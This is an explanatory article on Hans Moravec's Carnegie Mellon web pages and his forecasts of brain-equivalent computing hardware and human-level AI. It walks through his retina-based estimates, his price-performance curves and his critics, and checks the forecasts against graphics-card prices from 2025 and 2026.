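# Hans Moravec's Carnegie Mellon web pages and their forecasts of human-level AI

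## What are Hans Moravec's web pages, and what do they forecast?

Hans Moravec (born 1948) is a roboticist who worked at Stanford University in the 1970s and at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 1980. On his Carnegie Mellon web pages he collected essays, technical reports, figures and data from his whole career. In many of them he argued that artificial intelligence had disappointed because its computers were far too weak, and that the falling price of computing would remove that obstacle on a schedule one could estimate. In the best known of these texts, a 1998 essay, he forecast that hardware able to match the human brain would appear in cheap machines in the 2020s. On his home page he also promised mass-market robots before 2010 and fully intelligent robots before 2050.

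### The Stanford Cart

According to *Biography*, the long curriculum vitae on his site, Moravec spent his first years in Austria, grew up in Montreal and at age ten built a robot out of tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. He arrived at Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Lab in 1971 and took over a neglected vehicle called the Cart. Moravec (1980) recounts in his doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, that Stanford mechanical engineers had built the Cart in the early 1960s under a NASA contract to study how someone on Earth might steer a rover on the Moon.

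Moravec wanted the Cart to find its own way. A television camera on the Cart slid from side to side, taking pictures from several positions, and a mainframe computer linked by radio compared them. Nearby objects shift more between pictures than distant ones, so the size of the shift gives the distance. The program used a few dozen object corners to make a sparse three-dimensional map, planned a path, drove the Cart one metre and then repeated the process. Each metre took about ten minutes, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Stanford Cart in 1979*. Moravec's thesis abstract reports several indoor courses of 20 metres, each with three or four swerves around obstacles and each taking about five hours. An outdoor run went worse, partly because the shadows moved while the Cart crept along. It avoided two obstacles and hit a third.

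After his doctorate, Moravec went to Carnegie Mellon, where he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory from 1980 to 2005. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, which makes vision-guided mobile robots for industry, and became its chief scientist.

The Cart's slowness shaped Moravec's view of the whole field. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled learning from simple stereo vision in the early 1970s that the lab's PDP-10 mainframe was hopelessly underpowered. It could not do even this basic task in real time, let alone the work of a whole nervous system. He was looking back thirty years, but his writing from the period supports the account. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) estimated that the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow for the things people do most naturally, and he attributed this conviction to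 his vision work. A PDP-10 took at least 160 seconds to perform one elementary operation on a picture of a million points, such as subtracting the local average brightness, while the eye handles about ten pictures a second.

This view went against prevailing opinion at Stanford. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's thesis adviser, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theory. He repeated this in *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (1976), but allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in computing power Moravec wanted. Moravec answered with an analogy to aircraft, writing in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) that "With enough power anything will fly." An engineer with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing to get off the ground, whereas one with a strong engine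 can fly something crude and improve it by experiment.

### The site and its main texts

On his plain home page, under the line "Mobile Robots since 1963", Moravec links to his publications, presentations and a project archive, along with a 3D map made by one of his robots, the announcement of Seegrid's start in June 2003, his two books and five essays. The two forecasts for robots are listed at the top as "Highlights". The page ends with a block of well over a hundred misspellings of his name, presumably there for search engines.

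Moravec's *Publications* is the most useful page for most readers. It lists his work from a 1966 student program to 2004 and often names the editor who invited a piece. The list includes reports on robot vision for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and papers on orbital "skyhooks", time travel and the uses of magnetic monopoles. The book *Robot* also has companion pages with figures and commentary for each chapter. The most useful of these is for chapter 3, where *Supplemental commentary for ROBOT* links to the numbers behind Moravec's graph of computing power since 1900, so readers can check the curve themselves.

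Moravec stopped adding essays in 2004. The newest dated item on the publications list is from April of that year. He edited his curriculum vitae later, since it includes his move to an adjunct post in 2005. The home page was still online in July 2026 and still included its forecast for 2010.

The texts that matter most for the forecasts are these:

- *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (dated May 1976 on the document, May 1975 in the list): computers fall short of brains by a factor of a million, and electronics could close the gap in a decade.
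- *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978): the same case, with a closing part on intelligent machines as a new stage of evolution.
- *Intelligent Machines* (1977): an amalgam of those two essays.
- *Mind Children* (1988): his first book, with a more careful estimate of the brain's computing power and a date for affordable hardware.
- *The Universal Robot* (1991): a thousandfold gain in computer power within ten years should allow robots with the senses and movement of reptiles.
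- *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (written 1997, published 1998): the fullest short statement of the argument.
- *Robot: mere machine to transcendent mind* (1998): his second book, with revised figures and a much longer view of the future.
- *Ripples and Puddles* (2000): a reply to people who think that AI already has enough hardware and lacks only concepts.
- *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000): computers will take over information work and leave a vast number of physical tasks for robots.
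- An article on robotics for *Encyclopædia Britannica* (2003): robots are likely to reach the human level within fifty years, provided that progress keeps its pace and a large industry grows up around it.
- *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004): a one-page history of how his own dates had changed.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, invited the 1998 essay for the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism*. (Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits.) In *ANNOUNCEMENT*, Bostrom (1998) told a mailing list on 23 March that the issue was out, and he included the essay's abstract. The journal later changed its name to the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, so citations of the essay differ in the journal name they give.

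Much of the essay overlaps with chapter 3 of *Robot*, which came out that November. When the economist Robin Hanson (1998) complained in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that the essay did not anticipate objections and seemed more like a chapter of a popular book, Moravec cheerfully agreed that it was one. He said he was better at making up ideas than at fighting for them. The printed exchange with Hanson and other readers supplies some of the defence that the essay lacks.

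### The argument in three steps

Moravec treats the brain's work as computation and measures it in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one elementary step of a computer program, such as adding two numbers, comparing them, or fetching something from memory. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) compares part of the eye with computer vision programs and arrives at about 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10^14 instructions per second. This is his figure for human-equivalent computing power, the speed a machine would need if it ran very efficient programs that did what the brain does. It does not imply that anyone has written those programs.

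MIPS is a rough measure. Anders Sandberg, another of the journal's commentators, pointed out that the result depends heavily on the test program and the processor's design. Moravec replied that MIPS was just a convenient common notation, and that he took his recent numbers from standard test suites, which usually agreed to better than a factor of two. Figures for older machines are less certain. For example, Moravec rates the KL-10, the Stanford lab's computer in the late 1970s, at 1.5 MIPS, while Stanford University's history *Stanford Cart* gives it about 2.5. Such differences hardly matter against a millionfold gap. Makers of AI chips now count FLOP/s, arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second, which convert to MIPS only loosely.

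Moravec tracks price-performance, the amount of computing that a fixed sum buys. His graph shows the MIPS in $1,000 worth of computer from 1900 onward. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998), the online preview of chapter 3, gives a doubling time of two years for the 1950s, 1960s and 1970s, 18 months for the 1980s and one year for the late 1990s. Ten doublings, a gain of roughly a thousandfold, take twenty years at the first of these rates and ten at the last, so the forecast depends heavily on which doubling time one projects forward.

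These two steps give a date only for the hardware. To forecast AI, Moravec also needs the claim that AI improves as the computers running it improve. He told Hanson that under current circumstances computer power was "the pacing factor for AI", which Hanson disputed.

Moravec's evidence comes partly from computer vision, where a program could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, a complex grey patch at 10 MIPS and a road at 100 MIPS. The rest concerns research budgets. He writes that AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 machines in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. Their budget per machine therefore shrank a thousandfold in about twenty years, while price-performance, doubling every two years, grew a thousandfold. The two trends cancelled out, and AI stayed at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec compares to the brainpower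 of an insect. After 1990 machine prices could not fall much further, and the power available to each program began to double yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. In the same years machines began to read text, recognise speech and drive across country.

The coincidence in timing is striking and offers an explanation for how the field could stand still while the computer industry advanced rapidly, but it doesn't prove that one caused the other. Moravec based it largely on tasks such as vision and speech, where the need for computing power is most obvious.

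### Three forecasts with three dates

People usually quote Moravec's date for sufficient hardware, by which he meant affordable hardware. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. He expected the largest supercomputers to have the necessary power by about 2008, but thought nobody would use one for work that any person can do. In the abstract of the 1998 essay, he predicts affordable hardware in the 2020s, and in the text he predicts that home computers will reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

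Moravec expected human-level AI, a machine that performs about as well as people across the range of mental tasks, to come later than the hardware for it. His home page gives the date as "before 2050", and the *Britannica* article's forecast of fifty years from 2003 is close to that. His 1998 essay compares computer progress to a flood rising over a landscape of human skills. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, already underwater, chess in the foothills, and movement and social life on the peaks, which he expected the water to cover within another half century. That leaves about twenty years between the hardware and the AI. This would allow time for experiments and data gathering, and he told Hanson that bigger AI systems would need far more of both than anyone had yet attempted.

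Moravec himself did not always distinguish the two dates. He introduces *Robot Predictions Evolution* as a history of when he expected human-level robotic intelligence, yet nearly every date in it is for computing power. Others have conflated them too. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese report on a new interview with Moravec at 77, describes the graph in *Mind Children* as two lines of computing capacity that cross after about forty years. That crossing is a claim about hardware, but the report then says Moravec announced that machines would soon surpass the human brain.

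Moravec expected useful robots to come first, and this was the forecast he staked his own career on. On his home page he predicted "mass-market utility robots before 2010", meaning machines for limited jobs such as cleaning and transport. He had already pushed the date back once, since a January 1998 report on his publications list has "before 2005" in its title. These robots needed far less computing power than a human brain has. In 2004 Seegrid was building vehicles that steered by sight with about 1,000 MIPS on board, which Moravec equated with the brainpower of a guppy.

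## How did Moravec get from the retina to a date?

Moravec needed a part of the brain whose function he could describe well enough to program. He chose the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it unusually well and roboticists had already written programs that do similar work on camera images. He based his forecast on two extrapolations, one from the retina to the whole brain and one from the computers of 1997 to those of the 2020s.

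### From the retina to 100 million MIPS

A human retina has about 100 million neurons, but only a million fibres carry its results to the brain. In his 1998 essay, Moravec treats each fibre as reporting one thing about one small patch of the image: an edge or a movement. The retina refreshes these reports about ten times a second, and a vision program needs about 100 instructions to produce one of them. The rest is multiplication:

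- One million detections at 100 instructions each take 100 million instructions per image.
- Ten images a second take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- A brain 100,000 times as large as the retina takes 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Most of the uncertainty is in the last step, where Moravec assumes that a given volume of brain does about as much computing as the same volume of retina. The factor of 100,000 is also high by his own measurements. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and a sheet of exactly that size would fit into a 1,500 cubic centimetre brain only 30,000 times. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec called the whole step "a risky extrapolation" and allowed about 50,000 MIPS for a gram of rat brain, or 75 million MIPS for a 1,500-gram human brain.

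Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS allows each of the brain's 100 billion neurons 1,000 instructions per second. He concedes that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. His figure is for programs that reproduce the combined function of about a thousand neurons without simulating the individual cells. Such programs already existed for detecting edges and motion, and he assumes that programmers will find equally efficient ones for the rest of the brain's work.

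### Two checks: memory and chess

Moravec estimated the brain's memory separately. Most of it seems to lie in the brain's about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. If each synapse holds one byte, the brain stores 100 million megabytes. That gives one megabyte for every MIPS, the same ratio he found in ordinary computers from the 1940s to the 1990s.

This neat match adds little support to the speed estimate. Moravec introduces the one-byte figure with "lets say", although Anders Sandberg thought experience with neural models supported it. The ratio in computers comes from customers, who keep asking whether to spend their next dollar on speed or memory. Moravec lists machines that depart widely from it, such as video processors with many MIPS per megabyte and data libraries with few.

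His other check used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It examined 200 million positions a second, using 256 specialised chips. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec argues that Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess at 1/30 efficiency, in which case the near-equal match supports the estimate.

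But nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. If Moravec had assumed 1/3, the same match would have implied a brain of 10 million MIPS, and 1/1,000 would have implied 3 billion. By his own numbers, efficiency can vary greatly from task to task. He rates human beings at less than a millionth of a MIPS when they do general calculation, which is less than one part in 10^14 of the power he assigns to the brain. Chess must lie somewhere between arithmetic and vision, but the Deep Blue result isn't enough to determine where.

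### Objections and other estimates

In the printed exchange that Hanson opened, Sandberg doubted that the retina could represent the brain. The retina is flat, highly optimised and repetitive in layout, whereas the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute much more in the same space. Moravec agreed that the retina was not typical and said he would use another structure if he had convincing programs to compare it with. He thought his figure could be too high, because evolution may have packed the retina unusually tightly to keep it thin and transparent, or too low, because freedom from that constraint may have allowed better designs elsewhere in the brain.

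Sandberg also proposed scaling by the number of neurons instead of by volume. By his figures, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower the estimate for the brain to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. He mistakenly concluded that Moravec's estimate might be ten to a hundred times too small, when his figures implied it was too large. Moravec didn't mention the error. He defended scaling by volume, arguing that evolution can produce two small neurons or one twice as large with the same materials and energy, so it should maximise computing per unit of volume.

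A third calculation by Sandberg does give a higher figure than Moravec's. He divided the cortex into about 100 million columns of neurons, each connected to about 1% of the others, which gives 10^14 links. At 100 pulses a second per link and one instruction per pulse, the cortex alone needs 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure for the whole brain. Moravec replied that pulse counts are a poor measure of useful computation, because the same amount of switching can produce very different amounts of finished work. That's a fair point, though Moravec had counted neural switching himself in 1976.

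Paul Hughes, another commentator, objected that neurons are not simple switches. He thought microtubules, protein tubes in a cell's internal skeleton, could raise the computing requirement at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had measured what a whole piece of retina accomplishes, rather than starting from neurons, so his total already included whatever happens inside the cells. That answers the objection for the retina, if detecting edges and motion is all the retina does, but cells elsewhere in the brain may make more use of their internal structure. Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational neuroscience researcher who joined the exchange, saw no evidence that microtubules compute anything.

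Other estimates fall on both sides of Moravec's. In *Brain limits*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle also started from the retina, but he allowed 100 additions for each fibre, repeated 100 times a second, which made his estimate for the retina ten times Moravec's. He then scaled up by neuron count, using a multiplier from 100 to 10,000, and arrived at 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second. Merkle noted that his result agreed well with Moravec's, but two estimates that share a method would tend to agree even if the method were wrong.

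In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith reviewed several methods of estimating the computing power needed to match the human brain for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker. His best guess was 10^15 FLOP/s, which is roughly ten times Moravec's figure, though FLOP/s and MIPS convert only loosely. Carlsmith's upper estimates were a million or more times higher than his best guess, so the true figure is much more uncertain than the tenfold gap suggests.

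### How the estimate grew

Moravec had reached a much lower number in the 1970s, in two ways. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, he began with vision. He supposed that the visual cortex was a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image. At ten images a second, human vision would therefore perform 10,000 such operations a second. A PDP-10 took 160 seconds for each operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. He reduced this factor to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture.

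For the whole brain, he used information theory. If a machine can move to any of N equally likely next states in time t, its computing power is log2(N)/t bits per second. A PDP-10 ran one instruction per microsecond, and each instruction combined one of 2^5 commands, one of 2^4 registers and one of 2^18 memory locations, for 2^27 possibilities. That gives 27 million bits a second, which he reduced to about 10 million because many sequences of instructions have the same outcome. The brain's 40 billion neurons, each switching on or off a thousand times a second, give 40 trillion bits a second. He described the brain as about a million times more powerful than the PDP-10. Since a PDP-10 ran at roughly 1 MIPS, this puts the brain near 10^12 instructions a second.

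John McCarthy thought the argument about vision could be tested without faster machines. In his *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec*, he wrote that if a thousand operations at 160 seconds each were enough to process a picture fully, the job would take 160,000 seconds, or less than two days. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy reasoned that he should be able to demonstrate the solution slowly. McCarthy also doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level vision even with a billion times the computing power.

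The 1978 revision of *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* contains a partial answer, though Moravec does not present it as one. His driving program needed several minutes per picture, and he often had to process tens of pictures to tell whether a change had helped. He could not try ideas that would make the program another ten or a hundred times slower. By this account, the slow computer held back the search for good vision programs. This is a more modest claim than saying that he had a program ready and lacked only a computer fast enough to run it, and it passes McCarthy's test.

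Moravec based his early dates on the price of transistors, which had fallen about tenfold every five years. In 1976 he expected a hundredfold fall over the next five years, as microprocessors found a mass market, and the usual tenfold fall over the five after that. A small computer somewhat weaker than a PDP-10 cost about $1,000, so a million dollars bought a thousand of them. By 1986 it would buy the equivalent of a million, "putting human equivalence within reach".

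Two years later, Moravec (1978) was more cautious in *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*. He estimated that matching a brain would take 10,000 of the largest scientific computers at $10 million each, or $100 billion in all. If prices kept falling at the usual rate, a single $10 million machine would be enough by the start of the twenty-first century. But his 1978 revision of the other essay kept the forecast of a million dollars in ten years.

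For *Mind Children*, Moravec turned to the retina calculation and got 1,000 MIPS for the retina, the same figure he used ten years later, but he put the whole brain at 10 trillion instructions a second, a tenth of his 1998 estimate. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article he adapted from the book, explains the lower figure. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times the volume, so he chose "a compromise factor of 10,000". He expected a supercomputer to reach that level in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. At his stated rate of a thousandfold every twenty years, a typical desk computer, which was a million times too weak, would get there in forty years. But the leading supercomputer of the day, the Cray 2, was 10,000 times too weak and would have needed nearly 27 years.

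| Text | Instructions per second for the brain | Basis | Expected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976) | about 10^12 | Visual cortex and neural switching | $1 million system, about 1986 |
| *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) | about 10^12 | The same | $10 million computer, about 2000 |
| *After Life* (1989) | 10^13 | Retina × 10,000 | Supercomputer about 2010, personal computer about 2030 |
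| *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) | 10^14 | Retina × 100,000 | Home computer before 2030 |

Between the last two rows, the target rose tenfold, but the date for a personal computer to reach it hardly moved because Moravec's newer price data showed computers improving faster.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, his 2004 history of these forecasts, Moravec remembers some of this differently. He says he scaled by neuron count in the 1980s, which would have given 1 trillion instructions a second, not 10 trillion. He also recalls the first forecast as requiring an effort on the scale of the Apollo Moon programme, costing "a few billion dollars" over about ten years. Neither the 1976 forecast nor the 1978 revision includes this condition. In both, a million dollars is enough once prices have fallen for ten years.

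An earlier draft may explain the difference, because he dates his first write-up to 1974. The billions also fit the prices of the time, since a million computers at $1,000 each would have cost a billion dollars, not counting the cost of connecting them. The difference still matters for judging his record. A forecast that depends on an Apollo-style project no longer applies if nobody starts one, whereas the forecast he circulated in 1976 depended mainly on the price of electronics.

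### The price curve

The second extrapolation starts from Moravec's graph of about 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. In the caption, *Faster than exponential growth in computing power*, Moravec (1998) reports a thousandfold gain from 1900 to 1940, a millionfold gain from 1940 to 1980 and a faster pace since. These gains correspond to a doubling time of about four years before 1940 and about two years from 1940 to 1980. On the graph's logarithmic vertical scale, steady doubling would make a straight line, but Moravec's line bends upwards.

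The economist William Nordhaus checked much of Moravec's data in *The Progress of Computing* (2001). He explains that Moravec rated early machines by the information they produced per second, assuming seven additions for every multiplication. Nordhaus verified most of the ratings back to about 1940 and 10 of the 18 machines from before 1943, though published figures for early machines could differ by a factor of three. His own results agree with Moravec's on the rapid growth after 1940, which he put at an average of 55% a year to 2001, a doubling about every 19 months. He found much slower progress before the war, perhaps a tenfold gain in a century. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, lists Moravec's file among the sources for his own chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing*.

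Moravec thought the line bent partly because engineers had begun using computers to design computers. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) turned this idea into a small model. The title refers to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist who used "singularity" for a point at which humans lose control of progress to machine intelligence. In the model, W is the world's knowledge and V is computer speed, and each addition to knowledge multiplies speed, so V = e^W.

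Moravec's model assumes that computing speed V grows exponentially with knowledge W, so that V = e^W. If people alone add to knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially over time, as in the familiar industry trend. If computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, which gives V = −1/t and becomes infinite at t = 0. If both contribute, growth looks ordinary for a long time, but speed also eventually becomes infinite. Moravec called the assumption V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect.

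In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) replaced the model with one equation, dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n). Starting from x = 1, its solution is (n/(n−t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. Any exponent above 1 therefore produces a singularity, though a very distant one if the exponent is close to 1. The units of time are arbitrary, so neither model gives a calendar date, and he used neither for the hardware forecast.

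### Twenty doublings

Personal computers had about 100 MIPS in 1997 and needed 100 million, a millionfold increase, or about twenty doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every 12 months, the hardware arrives in 2017, compared with 2027 at 18 months and 2037 at 24 months. Nordhaus's long-run average gives about 2029.

The choice of doubling time therefore matters at least as much as the dispute over the brain's computing power. If the brain needs ten times as much power as Moravec thought, the date moves back by a little over three doublings, or about five years at 18 months each. Sandberg's hundredfold increase delays it by about ten years. Moving from the fastest of the three doubling times to the slowest delays it by twenty.

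Extra money for computers would bring full AI forward only modestly in a model Moravec wrote for Hanson. The model assumes 1,000 researchers with 100-MIPS workstations, and that the cost of a given amount of computing power halves every year. The researchers would have enough power for full AI in year 20. Dismissing all but ten of them and giving each of those ten a $10 million machine would move the date to year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then.

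At Moravec's own rate of a doubling every year, computers would reach 100 million MIPS in 2017, and he did not explain why he wrote "in the 2020s" and "before 2030". The later dates allowed for a considerable slowdown. He expected existing methods to yield chips of more than 100,000 MIPS within about ten years, and from there a doubling every 2.2 years would be enough to reach 100 million by 2030.

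But Moravec did not expect a slowdown. In the mid-1970s, when the details on chips approached 3 micrometres, engineers had predicted the end of progress, but the industry then sped up. He thought that the similar worries of 1996 would also pass, and that components based on quantum effects would take over as ordinary transistors reached their limits. When David Villa, another commentator, asked why nobody was building a supercomputer for AI right away, Moravec replied that he was happy to work patiently "towards AI around 2020".

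## Did the computing power arrive on time, and did it bring human-level AI?

Moravec's hardware forecast came true in January 2025 if his $1,000 is in 1998 dollars, a graphics card counts as the computer, and only speed is considered. Home computers still have thousands of times less memory than he expected. He allowed twenty years between the hardware and human-level AI. Human-level AI has not fully arrived, but by late 2026 machines had come much closer to it than that gap would suggest.

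### What $1,000 buys

US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so Moravec's $1,000 equals about $2,000 today. The chipmaker Nvidia put its RTX 5090 graphics card on sale for $1,999 in January 2025, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils new GeForce RTX 5090, RTX 5080, RTX 5070 Ti* (2025). CG Channel's *NVIDIA unveils GeForce RTX 5090, 5080, 5070 Ti and 5070 GPUs* lists the card's speed on 32-bit numbers, the usual size in 1990s computers, as 104.8 trillion FLOP/s. If each arithmetic operation counts as one instruction, the card runs at 105 million MIPS, just above the target of 100 million. The RTX 5080, which had a list price of $999, runs at 56 million MIPS by the same count.

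In some ways, this conversion makes the card look better than it is. The speed is a peak that few programs reach, and the price doesn't include the rest of the computer. A complete $2,000 machine could have included an RTX 5080 at best, which has about half the speed Moravec wanted. But most AI programs can work with much shorter numbers, and Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5080* lists a speed of 1,801 trillion operations a second for the smaller card when it uses them. By that measure, a $999 card had eighteen times the speed Moravec wanted.

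The forecast fails if graphics chips are not counted. A good desktop processor might have 16 cores, each completing four instructions in each of five billion cycles a second. That makes 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of the forecast amount.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who joined the exchange that Hanson opened, had in effect asked Moravec about this possibility when he wondered why the cheap machine had to be a general-purpose computer. Moravec agreed that special hardware helped with graphics, but thought "the advantage may be fleeting". He had learned this in 1992, when he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot's mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. Graphics chips avoided this problem because neural networks, the programs behind current AI, consist mostly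 of the same few operations repeated on enormous blocks of numbers.

Going from 100 MIPS in 1997 to 105 million in 2025 takes twenty doublings in about 27 years, or one every 16 months. But graphics chips improved more slowly. *Trends in GPU price performance*, a study by the research institute Epoch AI of 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, gives a doubling time of 2.46 years for FLOP/s per dollar. At that rate, there would be fewer than eight of the twenty doublings between 2006 and 2025. That leaves more than twelve for the nine years before 2006, when even Moravec's fastest rate would have produced only nine. Several doublings must therefore have come from the switch to a different kind of chip. With a doubling time of 2.46 years from 1997 onward, his date would have been about 2046.

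Performance per dollar has been improving faster for the expensive chips in data centres. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* gives a doubling time of 1.7 years since 2023, although performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled in a year.

### Memory and rising prices

Moravec expected computers to have one megabyte of memory per MIPS, so a machine that matched the brain would have 100 terabytes. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about 3,000 times less. In his 1998 essay, Moravec divided a computer's memory by its speed to find how long it takes to run through its memory once, and he thought one second was about right for machines that deal with people. The RTX 5090 takes a third of a millisecond. Adding a home computer's main memory, usually tens of gigabytes, hardly changes the result. A few large hard disks could hold 100 terabytes, but they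 are far too slow to serve as working memory.

How much this matters depends on Moravec's guess that a synapse holds one byte. If it does, the card could store 32 billion of the brain's 100 trillion synapses.

The price of memory has also pushed the speed forecast back out of reach, at least for now. *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (Bendle, 2026) attributes that year's rise in card prices to the cost of video memory. *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that prices rose another 35% in three months that autumn. The RTX 5080 cost $2,000 by the end of October, according to *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000* (Stockton, 2026), and the RTX 5090 has since cost at least $5,000, according to *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000* (Tom's Hardware). So $2,000 bought 105 million MIPS in January 2025 but only 56 million in October 2026.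 Moravec's deadline of 2030 leaves some time for prices to fall.

His older hardware forecasts ranged from much too early to somewhat too late. In 1976 he expected $1 million to buy about a trillion instructions a second by 1986. The leading supercomputer of the mid-1980s, the Cray 2, ran at a thousandth of that speed and cost far more. His more cautious 1978 estimate, a $10 million machine around 2000, was about right, since by 1998 a $20 million supercomputer could do a few trillion instructions a second.

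*Mind Children* estimated that human-level AI would need 10^13 instructions a second and predicted that a supercomputer would reach that speed by about 2010. But in 2004 Moravec reported that Virginia Tech had already passed it by linking 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. The book predicted that a $1,000 personal computer would reach the same speed in 2030. Counting back from the RTX 5080 graphics card at 2.46 years per doubling gives a date of about 2019 for a card that fast.

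### Chess and the long stall

The date when hardware becomes powerful enough helps predict human-level AI only if progress in AI follows progress in hardware. Moravec's main evidence that it does is the period from 1960 to 1990, when the computing power available to AI programs stayed at 1 MIPS while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful.

Chess is a useful comparison because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity. Between 1956 and 1997, chess programs' ratings rose from 800, a beginner's level, to more than 2,700, the level of a world champion. The number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold over those years, and Moravec thought the rest of the improvement took only "a handful of good ideas".

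Chess suits Moravec's argument unusually well, though, because a faster computer lets a program look further ahead and play better without any new ideas. Few other problems work like that. His history of programs that read printed text is better evidence, because there more computing power made a different method practical. At 10 MIPS, the programs relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best programs of 1998 learned everything that way.

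### McCarthy, Hanson and Duch

John McCarthy thought AI lacked ideas, and Moravec later recalled him joking that the field needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In his 1976 comments, McCarthy called Moravec's claim that researchers already knew brute-force solutions to most AI problems "simply false", but Moravec kept the claim in his 1978 revision. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec conceded that a shortage of ideas could plausibly seem to be the problem in reasoning, but he called this diagnosis "preposterous for sensing" because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second, enough to overwhelm any computer of the time.

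McCarthy was right about brute force, since nobody in 1976 had workable versions of the methods that now dominate AI. His bolder claim, that the existing machines were fast enough, remains unproven, because nobody has produced human-level AI on a 1970s computer. Better programs clearly help a great deal. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's figures for chips suggest that hardware contributes a factor of about 1.5. Better algorithms and economic forces such as competition must account for the remaining factor of three to seven.

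Robin Hanson asked whose computer was supposed to determine how fast AI progressed. If it was the median researcher's, he argued, one could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and spending their salaries on computers for the rest. If it was the largest machine available to anyone in AI, Moravec had to show that the largest machine had also stayed equally powerful until 1990. Moravec answered that AI's pooled budgets over decades would not have bought one serious supercomputer, and that nearly all the existing ones were used for nuclear weapons and codebreaking.

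He then built the model with 1,000 researchers. Each researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does each workstation. Because the cost of computing halves every year, giving everyone k times as much of it brings full AI forward by log2(k) years:

- Dismissing half the researchers doubles the computing power of the others and saves one year.
- Dismissing seven-eighths gives the remaining 125 eight times as much and saves three.
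- Keeping only ten gives each of them a hundred times as much and saves a little over six, which is how he got from year 20 to year 14.

Moravec's arithmetic is a little off. At his own prices, dismissing half the researchers would free enough money to triple the computers of the rest, but the correction changes the timing by only about seven months. He saw little point in a crash programme because extra money would make so little difference.

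Hanson replied that the model left out how many rounds of trial and error AI needs, what each one costs, and how the number of rounds depends on the number of researchers. He added that if extra people never got in each other's way, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of researchers once the hardware became cheap enough.

Hanson's other objection was that faster computers might not help with problems that depended on knowledge. Many researchers had avoided vision, speech and chess because those fields obviously needed fast computers, and had chosen problems where progress seemed to depend on how much a program knew. Moravec thought they had captured only the conscious surface of human thought and missed the "terabytes of accumulated knowledge" underneath. Hanson asked whether faster computers would help to collect that knowledge. Moravec hoped commercial robots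 would, since they would have to gather data from the physical world.

AI developers have since got much of that knowledge from text that people put online. Training a program on that text takes enormous computing power, so knowledge and speed turned out to be less separate than Hanson supposed. But it was lucky that so much text was available, and robots played no part in producing it.

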